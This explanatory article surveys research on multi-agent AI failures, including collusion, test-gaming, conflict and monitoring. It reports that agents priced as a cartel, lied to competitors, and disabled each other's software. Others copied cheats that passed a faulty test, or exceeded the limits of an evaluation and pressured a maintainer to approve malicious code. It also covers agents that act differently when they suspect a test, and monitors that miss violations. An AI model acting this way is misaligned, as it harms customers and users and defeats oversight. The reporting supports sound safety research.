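Agents that are harmless alone can do damage as a group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like the MineCollab builders who tore up each other's floors. In a conflict, agents whose goals partly differ end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. In Emergence World, for example, Flora burned down Kade's home, and Kade stole from Flora in return. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as the sale of a vote for credits, also in Emergence World.

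These failures need different remedies. Better communication would have helped the builders, but it would also make votes easier to sell. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can pursue selfish or unwanted goals more effectively.

### Does behaviour in games carry over to work?

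Agents' behavior in games may not predict their behavior elsewhere, for several reasons. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction and may treat a simulated town as more fiction. An impostor in Among Us lies because its role calls for it. In the rebuilt version of Emergence World, a single resident with a provocative profile committed most of the crimes. Mistakes in games also have few consequences, as the Gemini agents' hundreds of deaths in Minecraft showed.

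Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a related objection about tests much closer to real work. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. One agent pressured the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell commented in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks saying that the agents went rogue risks obscuring the human decisions that made the incident possible. The same concern could apply to Emergence World, where people wrote the profiles.

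Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, takes such incidents much more seriously. Agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen methods that nobody authorised, which suggests to him that the problem is hard to fix and not a quirk of one company's training. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some of its prompts were faulty. But some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so the setup doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

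Mitchell and Hobbhahn were discussing cybersecurity, but researchers at Emergence AI argue directly for testing agents in simulated worlds. Live Science reported that they compare ordinary agent tests to exams because the tasks are short and the environments tidy. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Satya Nitta and colleagues wrote that over long periods agents "begin exploring the boundaries of their environments" and sometimes find ways around the rules. A short test could miss behaviour that takes a week to appear, like the lies in the Claude town. But a long simulation can still be unrealistic, because agents can play a part for 15 days too.

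A better reason to study games is that companies deploy the same models and have them communicate in similar ways. The four Minecraft players were copies of a general coding agent, and a harmful shortcut could spread through a company's shared code much as their crafting fix did.

Games are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they will do it elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Until those studies are done, the best available check is to see whether similar failures appear when the same kinds of agents do work-like tasks.

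### Anthropic's tests with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests of this kind, all with the company's own Claude models. In one, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. Each agent had some facts that the others lacked. For example, all four might know the same three points in favour of candidate A, while each knows one different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent would then see three points for A and one for B. If they shared everything, they would see four points for B and three for A, so B would be the better choice if the points were equally important.

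Anthropic ran the test 400 times per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that everybody knew pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This problem is harder than MineCollab's hidden recipes because an agent without a recipe knows what to ask for, while here no agent knew what the others had left out.

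Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter might help, but it could also make them easier to deceive. In another test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Because one test rewards trust and the other rewards suspicion, making agents more or less trusting overall would improve one result and worsen the other.

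The miscoordination was more visible when Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the finished version, often because they clashed. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided these clashes by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

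To study collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in competition with each other. Each had the same costs and an instruction to maximise its own profit. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 items and earns

30 × (16 − 10) = 180

A seller that cuts its price to 15 takes all the customers and earns

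90 × (15 − 10) = 450

When one seller cuts its price, its rivals have to cut theirs too, which pushes the price down towards 10. By agreeing not to undercut each other, the sellers keep their profits and the customers pay more.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are more ambiguous, because copies of one model often make the same choice without any signal, and a seller may keep its price up because it expects its rivals to match any cut. Customers pay too much whether or not the sellers are colluding. Anthropic doesn't report collusion rates by model.

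The conflict test began with an ordinary mistake in assigning work. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in the way, and they began locking each other out and disabling each other's software.

Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some Mythos runs, one agent shut the others out before changing course, so a truce didn't necessarily mean that the agents had behaved well throughout. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. One agent looked for a performance measure that would seem neutral but favour its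 own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, though their users might not have wanted them to. In many runs that ended peacefully, the agents asked a person to intervene, which was probably the best response to contradictory orders.

Sonnet 4.6 also played the residents of the Claude town in Emergence World, who committed no crimes in 15 days. The three copies of Sonnet 4.6 that worked as programmers on a shared computer were less peaceful, probably because they couldn't all succeed, while the town's residents rarely wanted incompatible things. The comparison is rough because the two tests are very different, but it suggests that a model's good behaviour in a game is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations the game never created.

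### How one accepted cheat spreads

Vaid studied whether agents learn to cheat from their teammates. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required an agent that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent could follow these rules by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the problem. It could cheat by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

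Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two groups may have differed in other ways, since the cheats came from live teammates and were more likely to appear on tasks that tempted everyone. Vaid later dealt with this by planting the same cheat in the record and changing one detail at a time. In one of these experiments, 81 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, so the result doesn't depend on which teams produced a cheater.

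The 94% figure also comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents for each figure:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% with no cheats in view is probably due to the extra sentence in the team instructions about which code the system accepts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other tasks or other versions of Claude, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

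An accepted cheat could spread because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because it shows a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record also included an audit that reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Acceptance therefore mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat after learning it had been punished.

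Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had approved anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first copies appeared, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

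The cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test, so the results can't show how often such a chain would start or spread in ordinary work.

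### Testing groups as well as single models

Even a fairly low rate of cheating among single agents can become a problem in a team. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one member of a team of 16 will cheat is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 69%

If an automatic check then accepts the cheat, the other 15 may copy it. Testing each model alone would give a developer little warning of this. Vaid recommends letting models see other agents' graded work during safety tests. This would also show which models, like Claude Opus 5.5, don't follow a bad example.

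Groups can also fail when no agent breaks a rule. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they all started sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent checking that would be a nuisance from one agent can stop the system from working when a large group does it.

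Real incidents show some of the same dynamics. In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation and shared information through a channel nobody had intended them to use. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that one agent's reasoning for continuing included the words "peers doing it". He concludes that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to a group. But he points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the channel unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have made their behaviour worse without causing it.

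Developers publish few tests of agents in groups. According to Anderson, the only ones in their safety reports are basic tests of what Claude Opus 5 can do in a group, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. In that simulation, Claude lied to competitors and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. The game-like test revealed a side effect of training that Anthropic could remove, whether or not Claude would have done the same in a real business.

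### Do mixed groups need their own tests?

The agents in Vaid's and Anthropic's groups were mostly copies of one model, but a company may use agents from several suppliers. Prasenjit Dey of Emergence AI asks in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) how a business could be sure that a well-tested agent won't collude with a poorly tested one. In the same article, Akkil says both kindness and crime spread between residents of Emergence World. The published data on normative drift are too limited to establish this. Mixed groups can also fail for simpler reasons.

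Two agents that each follow a safe rule can be dangerous together, as Hammond and colleagues showed by training two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Either rule works if everybody follows it. When the two drove together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones might negotiate if they had time.

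Testing every combination would be impractical, since ten models can form 715 teams of four, counting those with several copies of a model. Developers could begin with the combinations their customers use, then replace one agent at a time to see whose behaviour changes. Less controlled projects could help them decide what to look for. In AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, 15 agents running on various models have worked together for more than a year. While they were testing a video game they had built, a DeepSeek agent became the group's taskmaster and demanded updates every 30 seconds. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, compares the project to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study. Because AI Village isn't a controlled experiment, it can suggest explanations for such behaviour but can't test them.

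### When a model suspects a test

A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it believes nothing real is at stake. Games are especially prone to this problem because a spaceship with two hidden killers is presumably easier to recognise as artificial than a test designed to look like ordinary work.

Suspicion can make a large test much less informative. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 independent runs, researchers can normally rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above about 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs and behaves differently when it does. Only the other 40 runs would show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and they would rule out only rates above

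1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

This is a worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and it may not always mention its suspicion. Researchers could measure the effect by giving agents the same dilemma in a game and in a realistic work setting, then comparing how they behave and how often they mention being tested. If agents betray partners in the game but not at work, the game results probably overstate the danger. Good behaviour in both would be more reassuring, but only if the agents believed the work setting was real.

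### Monitors that share the players' model

If agents behave differently when they suspect a test, developers also need to monitor them during real work. That may be getting harder, because pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The simplest arrangement is to have another copy of the same model check what the agents do, like the Observer in the Minecraft run, but that copy may share their blind spots. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a software project at once, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their version of the code.

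If two reviewers each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. The second reviewer adds nothing if they miss exactly the same violations. Anderson therefore recommends monitors that run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally models from different families.

One of Vaid's experiments shows that a monitor can work well even when it runs on the same model as the agents it checks. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed 172 cheats written by copies of itself and approved only one. These cheats were fairly easy to recognise because they broke an explicit rule, and a monitor could do much worse with violations that require judgement. Catching the cheats also didn't stop cheating from spreading. 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing the cheats in the shared record, even though nearly all of those were marked as rejected. Vaid suggests testing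 whether removing rejected work from the record would help.
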